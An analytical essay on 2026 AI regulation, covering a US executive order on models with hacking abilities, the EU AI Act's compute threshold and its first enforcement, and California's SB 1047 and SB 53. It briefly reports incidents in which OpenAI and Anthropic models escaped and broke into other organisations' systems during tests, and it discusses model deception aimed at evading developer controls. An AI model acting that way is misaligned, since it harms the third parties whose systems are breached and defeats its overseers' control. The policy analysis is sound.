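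Girnus's remark is unfair in one respect, because a developer that hid a model's dangerous ability in order to avoid regulation would be behaving much worse. But it identifies a real incentive problem. If a company's candour about its model becomes the grounds for a sudden ban, its competitors will have a reason to say less about theirs.

### Federal policy since June

Ten days before that order, President Trump had taken the opposite approach in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The head of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

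The section of the order covering the scheme also rules out a compulsory licence for new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the clause limits only what that section authorises, so Lutnick could still require a licence under older export law. Within two weeks, developers who had taken the clause as a promise that they would not need a licence found they were wrong.

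Much of the executive order concerns defense. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. This resembles the combination of staged access and defensive spending that helped the imaginary clinics most, but with very little spending, since officials only have to find out whether existing grant programmes have money for AI that detects flaws.

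The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. They finished it in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because the questions might help attackers or let developers train for them. There is less reason to hide the rules on who gets early access, since an excluded hospital or software company can't contest its exclusion without knowing the criteria.

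Congress was still debating stronger measures in December 2026, including the licensing bill described earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years, and Stan reports that the Senate draft would override them too. A federal law could therefore leave AI developers with fewer duties than they have now.

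### Europe's threshold

The EU wrote its AI Act, adopted in 2024, well before any particular model caused alarm. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these duties address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

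Since nobody can measure "high-impact capabilities" directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 mathematical operations. A common estimate for a language model is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations (6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13), just above the threshold.

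Training computation has practical advantages as a stand-in for ability. A developer can calculate it before training begins, while hacking skill can't be tested until the model exists. Officials can also compare the developer's figure with its records of chips and electricity. Among models of the same generation built with similar methods, those trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

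A dangerous model can still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its leading model of early 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The total also excludes the extra computation a model uses when it "thinks" longer to answer a question.

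The 10^25 threshold can also include models that are no longer exceptional. The definition of high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by the middle of 2025, and they can't all have been the most advanced. The Act deals with both errors by treating the threshold as a presumption. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add a model below it. This is better than a rigid cutoff, but it still requires somebody to assess the model's capabilities.

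### First use of the European powers

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use formal powers if the discussions don't resolve its concerns.

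The Commission used its formal powers quite soon. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that by late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October it disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had decided the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The office wanted information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

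The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. No fine has followed yet, so there is no evidence that the threat of one has made any model safer.

The law may not cover the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. If those lawyers are right, the gap is serious. A developer's most capable model may spend months inside the company before anyone else can use it, and a rule that applies only from release would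 not cover those months.

The incidents were also failures of control, not misuse. Europe wrote its rule to address both, but the rule's first serious use concerns only loss of control. The models' hacking ability made the failures worse, so testing for that ability is useful for both risks. Still, we won't learn from these investigations whether the Act keeps criminals from misusing AI.

### California says no, then yes

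California's Senate Bill 1047, which Ng opposed, covered only models above its thresholds for computation and training cost. Its sponsors feared that such models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't. Anthropic eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

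Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether people were using a model for anything risky. He also wrote that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He therefore accepted the case for precaution but objected to how this bill chose what to regulate, which amounts to disputing the fourth and fifth premises.

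Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In a report published in June 2025, they recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which adopted much of their advice. It keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation.

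The law has applied since January 2026, and its effect is hard to see so far because several large developers were already publishing safety plans. But their voluntary reports were sometimes late. In March 2025, Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety report. A legal deadline should at least prevent such delays.

The reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls also counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been injured in the break-ins of summer 2026, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own cases, so the reporting duty may not have covered some of the year's most informative failures. The state's first yearly summary of incidents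 isn't due until January 2027.

### Which premises had evidence?

The table rates the public evidence for each of the five premises as it stood when the measure took effect or, for SB 1047, when the governor vetoed it. For encryption, it uses the evidence from the mid-1990s, when the dispute peaked.

| Premise | Encryption controls | June 2026 order | EU duties | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
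| 1. Harm rises on balance | Mostly secret, and disputed | Good on attack, thin on defense | Mostly forecasts | Mostly forecasts | Forecasts, plus developers' warnings about biology |
| 2. The model adds to its substitutes | Weaker every year | Weak for the reported technique | Little, but the rule covers rivals | Little, but the bill covered rivals | Little |
| 3. Private parties won't correct it | Strong | Weak | Good reasoning, few cases | Good reasoning, few cases | Some, such as late safety reports |
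| 4. The rule would reduce harm | Some, against careless users | Plausible for hosted models | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Indirect, through better information |
| 5. It is worth the cost and beats milder rules | Weak | None published | No official estimate | Disputed | Fairly good, because it costs little |

The encryption controls had the best support on the third premise, since no software company had a commercial reason to help the NSA read its customers' messages. They were weakest on the second premise, and got weaker as foreign programmers caught up. Keeping a rule for years after its premises stop being true is a different mistake from adopting it too soon, and an expiry date would have made the first mistake harder to make.

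The Commission's 2021 estimate of the AI Act's effects doesn't include the cost of the duties on general-purpose models because they weren't yet in the proposal. Legislators added them during negotiations, and ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 made them urgent. European law has an advantage on the second premise because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether the developer is American, Chinese or French. But it can't stop a European criminal from downloading a Chinese model that its developer never offered in the EU.

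The June order was the most drastic of the five measures and had the least published support for the fifth premise. Officials could have taken milder steps, such as asking Anthropic to fix the weakness by a deadline, limiting the licence requirement to the countries named in the regulation they cited, or giving Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check. Any of these might have failed, but nobody has explained why they weren't worth trying for a week.

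SB 53 needed much less evidence to justify it because it restricts so little. It doesn't delay any model, and it adds few costs for a developer that already writes safety reports. If the feared disasters turn out to be far-fetched, the law will have required some unnecessary paperwork.

### What nobody can tell without a comparison

The records are good enough to establish some of what these rules did, without knowing what would have happened in their absence. Foreign companies sold strong encryption while American companies couldn't. An order about foreigners caused Americans to lose access to Fable 5. A training threshold failed to cover a leading model.

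It is unclear how much harm each rule prevented. No catastrophe followed the retreat on encryption, but that doesn't prove the controls had been useless, because criminals in the 1990s may have made mistakes that better software would have prevented. The absence of a disaster in June 2026 also doesn't prove that the order prevented one.

It is hard to tell whether the June order prevented attacks, even though it made a widely used model unavailable in one evening and the model returned 19 days later. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so there is very little earlier data for comparison. Other capable models stayed available throughout, and an attack planned in June might not appear until August. Researchers could learn more about the disruption the order caused, for example by comparing programmers who lost Fable 5 with similar programmers who had been using a rival's model.

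Comparing Europe with America wouldn't work well either. Developers usually sell much the same model in both places, so if the AI Act makes a model safer, Americans benefit too, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the law does nothing. Comparing models trained with slightly more and slightly less than 10^25 operations would avoid this problem, but a developer that wants to escape the duties can choose to stay just below that threshold.

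California's law is somewhat easier to evaluate, because its heaviest duties begin at $500 million of revenue. Researchers could check whether developers above that threshold started disclosing more in 2026 than those below it. But each group contains only a handful of companies, and the larger ones came under European enforcement the same year. Even a clear rise in reported incidents would be ambiguous. If developers reported 5 incidents in one year and 20 in the next, models might have become four times as dangerous, or there might have been 20 incidents in both years, with only a quarter reported in the first. Regular outside audits would help distinguish these explanations, because auditors could count the incidents that developers had failed to report.
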